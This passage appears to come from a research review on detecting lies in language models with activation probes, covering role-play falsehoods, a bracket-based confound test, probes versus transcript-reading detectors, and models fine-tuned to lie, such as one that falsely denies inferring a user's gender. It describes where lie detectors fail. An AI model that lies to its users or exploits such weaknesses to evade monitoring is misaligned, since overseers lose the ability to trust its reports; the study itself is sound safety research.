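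Role-played falsehoods therefore look more like lies than like mistakes, if the probes track truth. Von Klinski and colleagues give reasons to doubt that many of them do. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from 15 characters, such as a medieval physician. With this setup, the prompt alone reveals which responses are false, so they also placed both the true and the false response after the character's prompt. In another test, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the probe has to rank a correct answer in the wrong brackets above a wrong answer in the right ones. For 7 + 6, for example, it has to rank (13) above [11]. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

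| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a motive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

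The probe trained on instructions does well except when both responses follow the same prompt. It then does worse than chance, as one would expect of a probe that learned only the effect of an instruction. The scores in the last column are so far below 0.5 that most of the probes must be responding strongly to whether the answer obeys the prompt. Developers train models to be honest, so in most training data a false answer is also a disobedient one.

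Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row themselves. They added training questions where the prompt ordered the model to answer wrongly, so that answering truthfully meant disobeying. The probe's perfect score on the brackets is therefore unsurprising, but its 0.98 on role-play is a real improvement, since its training data contained no characters. The role-play result suggests that earlier probes failed because of their training data and not because the model had stopped representing the facts. Other confounding features probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the brackets and two similar tests but had an AUROC of 0.17 on role-play with the same prompt.

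### Comparing probes with reading the transcript

A probe is useful only if it reveals something that a reader of the transcript would miss. In *Liars' Bench*, a language model that read the transcripts was the best detector overall, but it couldn't detect false denials of knowledge. This is expected, because the honest and dishonest replies can be identical.

Cooney and colleagues made the most direct comparison on recent models. They suspected that many models fine-tuned to lie in earlier studies had no contrary belief to hide. They surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence of a contrary belief in most of them, which makes a probe's failure on those models hard to interpret. They therefore trained 13 models, based on Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, that write out their reasoning before they answer. One of these treats the user as female and reasons that a French translation needs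 feminine endings, but when asked about the user's gender, it denies having any information.

One of the two probes was modelled on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work, and the other was a new probe trained on replies to "Did you lie?" When prompts told the original Qwen models to lie, both probes and a classifier based on output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On the models trained to lie, the first probe and the classifier fell to about 0.5, and the new probe fell to 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82.

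This doesn't show that the activations contain less information than the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues selected models whose beliefs were visible in their written reasoning, which, as they acknowledge, favoured the detector that reads this reasoning. The probes were also trained on prompted lies, whereas the fine-tuned models had no instruction to lie in their prompts, so a probe that detects such instructions would have had nothing to detect. The probes' weaker results don't seem to be due to the models being newer or larger, since all four detectors tended to do better on prompted lies from more capable models, across 31 models with up to a trillion weights.

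### Four standards for calling a representation a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by Herrmann and Levinstein, proposes four conditions for treating a representation as a belief, each a matter of degree. The representation should be accurate on facts the model can be expected to have learned. It should be coherent, so that rephrasing a sentence leaves its value unchanged and negating it reverses the value. It should be uniform, so that the same decoding method works across subjects. And the model should use it when generating text, in the way one would expect of a belief.

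The best probes are accurate, and the results with Bob show that they can be accurate even when the model's output is wrong. Their coherence is less certain, because probes trained on negated statements usually handle negation, but a change of prompt can still reverse how they rank true and false answers.

Ying and colleagues found that a single linear probe trained on all their kinds of truth and lying worked well on all of them, so a general direction exists. However, they needed labelled examples of sycophantic lies to find a direction that covered those lies. Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity mainly so that researchers can decode beliefs in areas where they have no labels, and a direction that requires labels from every area doesn't let them do that.

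The evidence that models use these truth directions is the weakest, because the directions that generalise most widely are not the ones that most affect the output. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along directions specific to one subject, the model became more confident in correct answers, but pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse. Mallen and colleagues also found that edits had relatively little effect in the middle layers, where their probes transferred best.

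It is also hard to test whether a model uses a truth representation as a belief because, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, a deceiver needs true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does. One possible test is to take a model that is lying when it names Sydney as Australia's capital and edit its activations so that "Sydney is the capital" counts as true. If the edit changes a belief, the model should switch to another city to keep lying. If the edit only makes the model more inclined to assert the sentence, it should name Sydney with more confidence.
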